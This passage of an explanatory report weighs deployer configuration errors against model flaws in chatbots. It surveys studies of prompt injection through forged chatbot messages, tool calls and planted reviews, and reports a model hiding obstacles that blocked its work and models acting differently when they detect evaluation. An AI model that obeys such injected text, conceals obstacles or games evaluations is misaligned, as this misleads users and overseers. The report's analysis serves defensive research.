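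Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. When the researchers forged a chatbot message under the weak prompt, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote the program, while GPT-4o mini wrote it every time. GPT-4o mini still wrote it every time under the stricter prompt, but never under the one that banned programming. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it in nine of ten runs under the weak prompt, one under the stricter prompt and eight under the ban. Ten runs is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from one to eight. An owner who switched that chatbot from the stricter prompt to the one with the ban would have made it less safe while believing it was safer.

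For this reason, the averages can't serve as estimates for the web as a whole. Such estimates would require knowing which models the live chatbots use. Kaya and colleagues tried to find out by asking the chatbots when their training data ended, but gave up because many of the answers came from dates in the owners' documents.

The attack wording also favours the attacker, because the researchers drafted five versions for each goal and kept the one that worked best in trials. A bored customer would probably do worse, but a determined attacker with more time might do better.

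### Who could have prevented the misuse

These results make it possible to actually run the counterfactual test. The worst starting point that applies to all 11 models combines a weak prompt with a plugin that accepts forged chatbot messages. With that setup, the attempts succeeded in 65 of 110 runs.

- If the vendor alone fixes the plugin, so that the attacker can only send ordinary messages, successes fall to 11. That removes 83% of them.
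- If the owner alone switches to the prompt that bans programming, successes fall to 17. That removes 74%.
- If the owner alone switches to one of the four models that never complied, successes fall to zero.

The shares again total far more than 100%, so they can't be used to divide the blame, but each of these changes would have prevented most of the misuse.

The vendor was best placed to prevent this kind of misuse and had the least excuse for not doing so. The owner would have had to foresee the misuse, or to choose a model from the plugin's menu for its resistance to forged messages. The vendor only had to follow an old rule of web security, which is not to trust data from a visitor's browser, and its one fix would protect all its customers.

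On sites without the plugin flaw, the model matters more than the prompt, since one model produced nearly all the remaining failures. The dealership chatbot wrote a program for Chris White in 2023 without any forged messages, but none of the five OpenAI models in this experiment wrote a program in response to an ordinary request. The comparison is loose because Fullpath's prompt is not public, but it suggests that newer models prevent some misuse that once depended on how the deployer worded the prompt.

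The misuse still occurs, however. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers found in March 2026 that the support chatbot of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, would answer complex programming questions. One of them connected it to a coding program before the company changed the product to stop this. The chatbot ran on software from a vendor, IPsoft, and nothing published shows whether its instructions, its model or the vendor's code was at fault. Demand for free computing is strong. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services for other programs, 93% of which dated from 2026.

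### Tools and misplaced text

In another test, Kaya and colleagues gave the simulated chatbot a tool that notifies a particular Slack channel when a customer mentions certain topics. The attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company reads.

Stricter system prompts did not make the attack less successful. With ordinary visitor messages, it succeeded on average 3.7, 3.8 and 3.7 times out of ten as the prompt became stricter. With forged chatbot messages, the average rose from 4.8 to 6.7 and then 7.1. The researchers do not explain the rise. The stricter prompts did not mention the tool, so they contained nothing to discourage the model from following new instructions for using it.

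The choice of model mattered far more. With ordinary messages, the attack worked every time on Google's three models, in at least a third of runs on Anthropic's and in at most 2% on OpenAI's. (The study's text gives the range across providers as 20% to 100%, which again doesn't match its table.) Anthropic's models were among the best at refusing to write programs, so an owner could not have relied on one test to choose a model that would also do well on the other.

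The tool's own instructions, which vendors often supply, were a better place for a fix. When the researchers had a language model add rules against misuse to them, successful attacks fell by 40% to 75%, a large improvement from a change of wording, though a substantial share of attacks still succeeded. The attack relied on the fact that the model could choose the channel. If the tool's code had allowed only one channel, the link would not have reached the company-wide channel whatever the model did. OWASP's guidance on excessive agency recommends limits of this kind.

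The last test used a planted product review that contained instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results to a customer who had asked about a bottle. The attack's success depended mainly on where the plugin put the retrieved text. When the text arrived as the output of a tool, which models learn to treat as having no authority, the attack succeeded in about one in ten attempts under each of the three prompts. When the software added the text to the end of the system prompt, as at least three of the plugins do, the attack succeeded in an average of between three and four attempts in ten. Stricter prompts reduced success only moderately.

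This misplacement affected the more capable models most. Under the weak prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the planted review nine times out of ten when it was in the system prompt and once out of ten when it arrived as tool output. OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed it all ten times in the system prompt and never as tool output. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 ignored it in both positions. Kaya and colleagues think the stronger models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains. If they are right, a shop owner who paid extra for a better model could have become more exposed because of the vendor's choice. By the counterfactual test, a weaker model would have prevented the failure, but it would be odd to call the stronger one flawed for following text that the vendor had labelled as the owner's instructions.

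### How the vendors responded

Kaya and colleagues told the eight affected vendors about the forged messages in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin moved the conversation record to its own servers and, by December, had replaced its templates with stricter ones. The new templates explicitly ban programming, probably because customers had reported such misuse. The stricter templates help sites set up afterwards, but an owner who had already copied the old text would presumably keep it until someone changed it.

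The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but wrote that some customers' set-ups depend on modifying messages, "so it's a delicate balance to address this issue." Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but remains vulnerable. The researchers also told these two vendors about the risk from scraped reviews, and neither acted on it.

Vendors also made more basic errors. One plugin, used on more than 130 sites, sent the owner's secret OpenAI access key to every visitor's browser, where anyone could copy it and run up charges. The vendor only partly fixed this, even after a second notice. Four plugins exposed the system prompt in plain text. The researchers also came across live chatbots that disclosed email addresses and past conversations with customers, apparently because owners had supplied documents containing them. None of the plugins had a feature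 for removing such data, so owners had to notice it themselves. These leaks were therefore owners' errors, but vendors could have made them much less likely.

The two most popular WordPress chatbot plugins each had more than ten publicly catalogued vulnerabilities of the traditional kinds, so security researchers had examined them closely. Yet according to Kaya and colleagues, the plugins' failure to check the conversation record for forgery went unnoticed for almost two years.

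### Apps that do more than their stated purpose

Templates protect only the builders who use them, and on some platforms many builders start with little or nothing. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied small applications that people build on four platforms: OpenAI's store for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and files; ByteDance's Coze; Baidu's AgentBuilder; and Poe, which offers models from many providers. A builder on such a platform may need to supply only a description of the app.

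AgentBuilder publishes some of its apps' system prompts, so Zhang and colleagues could read 11,176 of them without tricking any chatbot into revealing them. A language model scored each prompt, and three volunteers who checked a sample agreed with 92 scores out of 100. It scored 43% of the prompts as placing no limits on what the app should do, compared with 3% or 4% of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues sampled. The two groups differ in many ways, including language and purpose, and an off-topic question may do less harm on an AgentBuilder app than on a shop's website. But the website chatbot vendor's templates probably explain much of the gap, since nearly all the website owners had inherited the rule limiting their chatbot from a template.

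Zhang and colleagues then tested how far popular apps could be used for tasks outside their purpose. They selected the 50 most used apps on each platform, excluded one that had gone offline, and gave the remaining 199 apps harmless tasks from about 20 categories, such as law, travel and programming. They counted an app as affected if it could do tasks from 15 or more categories. 144 apps (72%) met that threshold, including 49 of the 50 on OpenAI's store.

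This figure does not measure how often the apps caused harm. A writing assistant that also answers questions about the weather does no harm, and many builders may be happy for their apps to be versatile. Versatility becomes a problem when someone else pays for the extra work or when the task would embarrass the builder. The researchers could not tell these cases apart, because most popular apps do not publish their prompts and there was no way to contact the builders.

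Some of the extra abilities came from the platforms' defaults. OpenAI's custom GPTs start with web search and image generation switched on, so many apps could generate images without needing to. On AgentBuilder, the researchers found 258 apps connected to Baidu's map service and judged that 117 of them had no use for it, including one that gives advice on divorce. The platform had added the map service by default, and the builders had probably forgotten to remove it. This is a small-scale example of excessive permissions resulting from a vendor's risky default.

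To test the effect of better instructions, Zhang and colleagues rewrote a prompt without limits to resemble a well-designed one, then built apps with both versions on each platform. The rewritten prompt reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks by 5.3% to 80%, depending on the platform and its model. The largest reduction was on AgentBuilder, where an app went from doing 15 of 21 kinds of unrelated task to doing 3. The same restrictions were much less effective with Claude 3 Haiku on Poe. The researchers tested only one pair of prompts, though they repeated the procedure five times. The results agree with Kaya and colleagues' finding that how much good wording helps depends on the model. Apps that led the user through fixed steps, such as an IQ test with ten set questions, rarely did anything else.

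Seventeen of the 199 apps carried out plainly malicious requests without being tricked. The researchers did not see these apps' prompts, but they suspected that the builders had included a rule such as never refusing a user. They confirmed with their own apps that such a rule can disable some of a model's built-in caution. A builder might add one simply to keep a chatbot from being unhelpful. Of the errors in these field studies, this one is closest to the common idea of an amateur making a safe model unsafe with a careless sentence, but it affected fewer than one app in ten.

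### Custom GPTs and the models beneath them

*Beyond Jailbreak* compared apps across platforms, while other studies looked only at custom GPTs. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 95% of the custom GPTs lacked adequate protection against seven kinds of attack, including requests for phishing emails and for malicious code. The paper gives its sample as 14,904 apps, but it also reports that 20 apps, or 0.47% of those tested, resisted every attack, which implies that only about 4,250 were tested.

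They conclude that an app's resistance depends on its builder's practices, not on the underlying model, because the most and the least resistant apps named the same two models when asked what they were built on. This evidence is weak, since 11 of the 21 most resistant apps would not answer and chatbots are unreliable about their own workings. Zhang and colleagues give a better reason, noting that all custom GPTs use the same model. If so, differences between these apps must come from their settings or from chance.

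But the apps differed little on some attacks. Nearly 97% gave in to requests framed as role-play, as did several of OpenAI's own models when Ogundoyin and colleagues tested them without customisation. When almost every app on a shared model fails in the same way, improving the model would probably prevent more failures than thousands of separate corrections by builders. All eight uncustomised models refused to help with phishing, whereas 91% of the custom GPTs complied, so something about customisation seems to have weakened the refusal. The builders probably could not have known this, but OpenAI could have tested for it before listing the apps.

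*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), a study of 10,000 custom GPTs, found that longer defensive instructions were generally better at keeping a builder's instructions secret. It also identified eight apps that collected personal data they did not need.

Counts of rule-breaking apps are weaker evidence of configuration errors, because some builders break the rules on purpose. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 782 custom GPTs and found that more than half violated OpenAI's policies, according to a summary by Ogundoyin and colleagues. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a project that collected over 750,000 custom GPTs and identified thousands of violations, including apps that sent users to malicious websites. Such apps do what their builders intended. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines chatbots whose owners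 instruct them to manipulate customers, so violations by ordinary shops' chatbots may also be deliberate.

All the models in these field studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later results on written rules are mixed. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) found that putting an organisation's rules in the system prompt reduced violations by every model it tested, at least for single messages. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on 200 cybersecurity incidents and found that one policy text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither test involved a shop's chatbot, but the Claude result resembles Kaya and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash did more programming after they banned it.

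None of the field studies collected data on the training of site owners or app builders, and Kaya and colleagues call the plugins' customers "non-expert" without having measured their expertise. The typical builder on the app platforms may be even harder to characterize. Zhang and colleagues found that 19 developers on OpenAI's store had each published more than 1,000 apps, including one who had published 8,530. These developers have had plenty of practice but are very unlikely to have tested every app.

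## Tests of whether models obey well-written instructions

When a chatbot breaks a clear and complete system prompt, the model is at fault. Incidents with live chatbots are rarely this clear-cut, because somebody can usually find a gap in the prompt afterwards. Researchers avoid this problem by writing the instructions themselves and then testing the model in situations that encourage it to break them.

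### Building a conflict and scoring the answer

Most of these tests put a rule in the system prompt and a conflicting request in the user's message. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) generated 499 such conflicts for *IH-Benchmark*. In one, the system prompt forbids the word "example", and the user either asks the model to say the word or asks for "a couple of examples", which invites the model to break the rule without mentioning it. Other rules restrict the chatbot's topics, keep information secret, require accurate reporting or limit the use of tools. Another 299 tests pair a system-prompt rule with a compatible request. Without these controls, a chatbot that refused everything would look obedient, because a refusal satisfies most prohibitions.

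*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) describes a finer scoring method, with separate counts for answers that follow the system prompt, answers that follow the user, refusals, and attempts to do both. The difference matters to deployers because a chatbot that refuses needlessly may lose a sale, while one that obeys the user may give away a refund.

A program can check some rules, such as a banned word or a required format. For other rules, researchers usually have a second language model judge the answer. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models comparing two answers often preferred the one that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On a set of fairly simple conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing, so a benchmark that used them would give higher scores to models that disobey the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues gave their judge detailed rubrics,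 and its pass-or-fail decisions matched human decisions on all 300 answers they checked.

### How often recent models obey

On average, the 32 model configurations that McCauley and colleagues tested followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases where it conflicted with the user's instructions. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1% and the open model Qwen 3 235B in only 60.4%. Newer models had replaced the first two by November 2026. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in weaknesses in models, though the best models' scores are not alarming.

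Models obey some rules much more reliably than others. They stayed within a list of permitted topics 97.1% of the time, so they handle the kitchenware shop's products-only rule well. They obeyed a ban on a specific tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on using any tool only 53.2% of the time. A deployer who does not want a chatbot to use its tools should therefore disconnect them rather than rely on a sentence in the prompt.

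Wording made a large difference to whether models obeyed a rule, even when its simplest version was clear. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain statement of each rule with a reinforced version, which added an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule and closed loopholes such as writing a forbidden word in code. The table shows the percentage of direct challenges in which each model obeyed.

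| Model | Plain rule | Reinforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1 | 70.6 |
| Average of all 32 configurations | 78.3 | 93.2 |

Reinforcement cut the average failure rate from 21.7% to 6.8%, a reduction of about 69%. Keeping the plain rule and choosing GPT 5.4 would have cut the rate to 1.6%. By the counterfactual test, most of these failures involve both the wording and the model. But a shop owner who writes "never offer a discount" has given a clear instruction, and it would be unreasonable to call the prompt defective because it did not also forbid offering a discount in code. A model that breaks the plain rule therefore has a flaw, even though an expert could have worded the prompt to compensate for it.

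The average fell to 85.0% with a third version of each rule, which also dictated the exact refusal that the model should give. A model that kept the rule could still fail this version by getting the refusal wrong, so the drop doesn't show that the rule itself became less effective.

Some models often fail to follow even a clear rule. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system prompts and users over format, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by where an instruction appeared. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its internal activity showed which instruction it would follow. In a test on four conflicts, altering that activity raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The instructions stayed the same, so the original failures came from the model. It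 is uncertain whether the result would apply to safety rules.

Instructions hidden in material that a tool returns are a harder test. In 1,824 conflicts of this kind, the models that McCauley and colleagues tested ignored the hidden instruction 69.6% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored it every time. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok 4.20's rate from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. How much a deployer's warning helps can therefore depend heavily on the model, as it did in the experiment on website chatbots.

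### More rules and longer conversations

A prompt can also fail because it contains too many instructions. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that text" to the prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game. The users did not challenge the rules. Models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules neared 20. The real prompts that the researchers collected from OpenAI's store for custom GPTs and the free chatbot platform HuggingChat contained 5.1 checkable rules on average.

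*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more gradual decline. Models obeyed a rule 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 rules, GPT-4o obeyed each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. These results may differ from the game's partly because the two teams counted different things. If GPT-4o's lapses were independent, an answer would satisfy all 19 rules only about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046). An owner who checked one rule at a time would then see a fairly obedient chatbot, even though nearly every answer broke at least one rule.

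Some of the rules conflicted, such as a request for easily skimmed text and other formatting rules. But GPT-4o also mostly stopped using analogies and examples when the request for them was one of many, even though Yang and colleagues saw no obvious conflict with the other rules. Leaving rules out can even help. When they had a program search for the best selection of rules for Llama 3.3, it dropped about half, and average performance on the full list, including the dropped rules, rose by 3.8%.

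Long conversations pose a similar problem. Mu and colleagues filled conversations with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and then checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to follow system prompts did worse with more examples when they were spread over several turns, but not when they all came in one message. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini resisted these distractions much better than GPT-4o.

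All the models in these two studies are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The limit on useful instructions has probably moved, but OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* still advises developers to revisit their task prompts to avoid "bloated context". McCauley and colleagues used only one user message per test, so their scores may overstate obedience in long conversations.

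### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Nobody writes everything they want into a prompt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard leaving things unsaid as a common feature of human language. A shop owner doesn't tell a new shop assistant to answer in the customer's language or to avoid insulting people, and expects much the same common sense from a chatbot.

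Yang and colleagues measured how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The sources included real prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of mistakes. The researchers kept only requirements that at least one human annotator considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

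In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That is a strict threshold for a correct guess, and models often met the other requirements some of the time. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

The models were good at guessing what almost everyone wants. They reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as giving a summary first, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Rules that prevent safety failures are often conditional in this way. For example, Tessa's dieting advice might have been harmless for many people but was dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

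People who write prompts also seem to put effort into instructions that models often don't need. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told to, and Yang and colleagues conclude that developers struggle to identify what they need to specify. The prompts came from Anthropic, Google and popular custom GPTs, so the difficulty is not confined to beginners.

### When the model changes and the prompt does not

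A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so in its next version. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that readers could skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

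Suppose the kitchenware shop's prompt never told the chatbot to give customers a phone number for complaints. The old model usually gave the number anyway. Then the provider updates the model, the chatbot stops giving the number, and customers with leaking kettles can't reach anyone. The owner has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

One investigator could report that the prompt was incomplete, and another that the model guessed badly. Both would be describing the same event, because each description means that the prompt omitted something the model did not supply. Both count as causes under the counterfactual test, since either adding a sentence about the phone number or keeping the old model would have prevented the failure. The prompt was just as short before the update, and nobody would have called it a configuration error then.

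Choosing between the two descriptions requires a standard for what a model should infer. One reasonable standard is what a sensible new employee would know without being told. She would know not to sell a car for $1, so a chatbot that does so is flawed, whatever its prompt omits. But she would have to be told that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, so leaving that out of the prompt is the owner's error. The phone number falls in between, and two careful people could classify it differently. An incident count that assigns each case to a single category will therefore depend partly on what its coders expected a model to infer.

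The update gives some reason to hold the provider responsible, because the provider knew the model had changed. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers list everything they need from a chatbot, including requirements the prompt doesn't state, and test the chatbot against the whole list whenever the model changes. Few small shops are likely to have such a list.

### Why one successful test proves little

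Owners who test their chatbots may stop after one good answer, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. The researchers wrote 136 questions that most people find easy and made three close variants of each, for instance by changing names or the order of clauses. They gave all 544 questions to 18 recent models, six times each.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model was right in *c* of its six tries at one version, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

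C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *c*. One mistake in six tries lowers this from 100% to 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the score for the whole family of questions. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular versions of a question. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from versions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest from versions it got wrong only sometimes. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one but had little trouble with the other three. An owner who repeats one test question many times will find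 occasional failures but miss a different wording that always fails. For New York City's chatbot, "nyc" sometimes seemed to be such a wording.

Kelly and colleagues used no system prompt, kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often chatbots break their instructions. On text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. But the arithmetic applies to any chatbot. If one broke its returns rule in 3% of relevant conversations (an invented figure), a single test would look fine 97% of the time, and the owner would need 99 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

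Formal benchmarks will also overstate how well a model obeys a shop's prompt if the model behaves better when it detects a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

### Making up for a model's weakness

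A deployer who knows about a weakness can sometimes compensate for it with instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions.

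The weakness was in the model, and a change in configuration offset much of it. If another company used the same model without such instructions and its agent didn't disclose that a file was missing, the company's configuration would have contributed to the failure, but only by lacking a remedy for someone else's flaw. OpenAI's staff could write the remedy because they had measured the problem. A school or a shop would first have to discover that the model tends not to report obstacles, which is hard to notice because its replies leave them out.

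A model's reliability can also depend on its settings. Many models let the deployer choose how much the model reasons before it answers, and less reasoning usually costs less. Kelly and colleagues found that lowering this setting from high to low cut Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score hardly changed between its highest and low settings. Depending on the model, an owner who lowers the setting to save money could therefore make a chatbot much less reliable, or hardly affect it, without touching its prompt.

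### Whether better models will solve the problem

Configuration errors will probably matter less as models improve. The best models already obey plain rules nearly every time, and *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt. Training can help small models too. After Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on realistic system prompts, it outperformed GPT-4o mini on all their benchmarks.

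Stronger models are also better at meeting requirements that their instructions leave out. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. If a model needs fewer instructions, its deployer has fewer chances to write a wrong or contradictory one.

One objection to relying on better models is that they will also follow bad instructions more faithfully. Let *g* be the chance that a model behaves as the deployer wants when the prompt has no rule on the matter, and *o* the chance that it obeys a rule in the prompt. Forgetting a useful rule lowers the chance of the desired behaviour by *o* − *g*, while a mistaken rule produces the wrong behaviour with probability *o*. In an invented example, an older model has *g* = 50% and *o* = 80%, and a newer one has *g* = 80% and *o* = 98%. Forgetting the rule lowers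 the chance of the desired behaviour by 30 percentage points in the older model and 18 in the newer one, but a mistaken rule produces the wrong behaviour in 98% of the newer model's conversations, up from 80%.

This assumes that a model obeys mistaken rules as readily as correct ones. A model that follows the spirit of its instructions should reject an absurd rule, such as selling cars for $1, but it has no reason to reject a 60-day limit on returns, which is a normal policy that this shop has abandoned.

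Little direct evidence supports the reply, because benchmarks rarely give models instructions that the writer didn't intend. In the experiment on website chatbots, some of the stronger models were the most likely to obey a planted review once the plugin had placed it in the system prompt. The way researchers score obedience also supports the reply. McCauley and colleagues count it as a success when a model reports the information it receives accurately and completely, despite pressure to distort it. A model with a perfect score on those tests, given the shop's old returns document, would tell every customer that they have 60 days to return a purchase.

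Better models should therefore reduce failures caused by missing rules that any sensible person would infer. They can do much less about wrong facts and private preferences, because their training doesn't cover what this shop decided last month. A capable model might still detect that the old document contradicts the returns page on the shop's website and check with staff which one is right, if the owner has given it both texts and a way to contact them.

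## Observation of non-specialists writing chatbot instructions

Researchers write the instructions in obedience benchmarks carefully, but many real chatbots run on instructions written by teachers, shopkeepers and other non-specialists. In a few studies, researchers have watched non-specialists at work or collected what they built, which provides direct evidence of the errors they make.

### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

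In the founding study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked only ten people, none of them AI experts, to improve a chatbot that talks its user through a recipe. Each participant had up to an hour.

Most of the non-specialists declared success after a single good reply. After a single bad one, they tended to conclude that the model could not do what they wanted. They ignored the software's tool for testing prompts systematically.

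Seeing a prompt succeed or fail can lead its author to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a prompt works in half of all conversations (an invented figure). One author sees it work and keeps it, which leaves a faulty instruction in place. Another author sees the same prompt fail and gives up on the model, though a small change to the wording might have been enough.

The participants also instructed the chatbot as they would a person. A new colleague who hears a rule once will usually apply it to similar situations and ask about anything unclear, but a language model may do neither. In its summary of the study, *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions the related problem that the participants' prompts did not generalise.

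Ten people are too few to show how common these habits are. The group was also more technical than the general public, so ordinary shop owners might do worse. The study used a version of GPT-3, which was much worse than current models at following instructions and filling in what the instructions left out, so talking to a chatbot as if it were a person is less of a mistake now. Trusting a single trial is still a mistake, although it does less harm when failures are rarer. The study had no comparison group of experts, so it could not show that these habits are unique to non-specialists.

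### What 87 educators wrote

A much larger study followed chatbots from their first draft to their use by students and staff. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 people who worked in higher education and took an online course about AI. The non-technical course was designed to take about 36 hours and covered what AI can and cannot do, how to write prompts and how to judge a model's answers.

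About halfway through, each participant built at least one chatbot on Playlab, a non-profit platform where people create chatbots by writing a system prompt in ordinary language. Participants built 214 chatbots in total and could release them to real users. Playlab stored the prompts and all the conversations, which came to 17,407 messages between February 2025 and July 2026. A language model classified this material, and the researchers checked a tenth of the classifications.

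These educators had more training in prompt writing than most people who set up a chatbot. Probably few of them were specialists in machine learning or security, but Xiao and colleagues do not report their technical backgrounds.

Twenty-seven of the 214 prompts were unedited copies of a starter template. The other 187 all told the chatbot what it should do, but they were less consistent about what it should not do:

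| What the prompt addressed | Share of the 187 authored prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one task for the chatbot | 100% |
| At least one limitation | 71.1% |
| Accuracy or the range of permitted subjects | 57.2% |
| Withholding direct answers | 32.6% |
| Diversity and inclusion | 39.6% |
| Invented answers | 9.6% |
| Confidentiality | 1.6% |

About 18% of these prompts mentioned neither a limitation nor an ethical concern.

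A missing instruction is a configuration error only if including it would have made a difference. A chatbot that helps staff draft lesson plans may not need an instruction to withhold answers. A warning against inventing facts may have little effect, because a model can't always detect its own inventions. Yang and colleagues found that models already meet many of the requirements that people write down. These percentages therefore describe what educators thought to include and aren't an error rate.

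The template seems to have influenced the prompts more than the lessons did. It had a slot or a stock line for each component of a prompt, such as the chatbot's role and the steps it should follow. Nearly 90% of the 214 prompts contained a role and steps that the educator had written, but only half contained a prohibition or a limit on scope that the educator had written. Many educators left stock lines unchanged. Among the prompts where the educator had not written a style instruction, 96% still had the template's "Provide clear and concise responses". About 13% of the prompts still had unfilled blanks, and a few of those chatbots reached users.

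The course also taught educators to include worked examples and to tell the chatbot to reason step by step, but the template had no slot for either technique. Educators included worked examples in 31% of the prompts and step-by-step instructions in only 2%. The missing slots may not fully explain these low rates, since a chatbot that answers questions about a syllabus has little need for either technique. But the pattern resembles the one on business websites, where most owners kept the vendor's default template.

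### Testing for the cooperative student

The educators held at least one test conversation with 83% of their chatbots before releasing them. But the median educator held only three in total, and five enthusiasts held half of all the test conversations. Of the chatbots that were tested, 61% were tested on only one day.

Xiao and colleagues sorted the testing into four kinds. The last column shows the most thorough kind each educator did on any of their chatbots.

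| How the builder tested | Chatbots | Educators |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests and refinements | 14% | 23% |
| A few tests without much refinement | 29% | 38% |
| Casual or inconsistent exploration | 39% | 23% |
| Little or no testing | 19% | 16% |

The 14% figure may be too low because Playlab keeps no history of prompt changes, so the researchers had to infer refinement from the conversations. An educator who reworded a prompt five times and asked the same casual question after each change might not look like a careful tester.

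The design of the authoring software may encourage brief testing. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) describes chaplains designing a chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Builder, where they typed instructions on one side of the screen and a test question on the other. This layout makes it easy to try a question, but testing many questions this way is slow.

Of the 214 chatbots, 36 reached their intended users, who held 902 conversations with them. Xiao and colleagues listed the ways people used each chatbot and checked whether its builder had tried the same kind of use beforehand. Builders had done so for 91% of ordinary uses but only 26% of what the study calls adversarial uses.

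"Adversarial" use here covers jailbreaks as well as students asking for the answer to a problem, asking the chatbot to write their work, or looking for ways to avoid detection. Users tried at least one of these on 14 of the 36 chatbots. Counting each kind of misuse once per chatbot, there were 23 cases, and the builders had tested six of them. Users asked eight chatbots for the answer to a problem, but builders had tested only two of those eight with such a request.

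The 26% figure is based on few cases, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an educator who tests a chatbot naturally plays the cooperative student it was designed for. Teachers know that some students look for shortcuts, and about a third of the authored prompts told the chatbot to withhold direct answers, so ignorance of students is not a good explanation. The educators used this knowledge when they wrote the prompts but seldom when they tested them.

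### More testing did not mean fewer failures

Carelessness does not appear to have caused most of the failures, because the chatbots with the most testing did not fail least. Across the 36 chatbots in use, the correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that more testing always went with fewer failures. Failure rates also did not differ significantly among the four kinds of testing.

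This result is too imprecise to show that testing is useless. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation *r* from *n* cases is

tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

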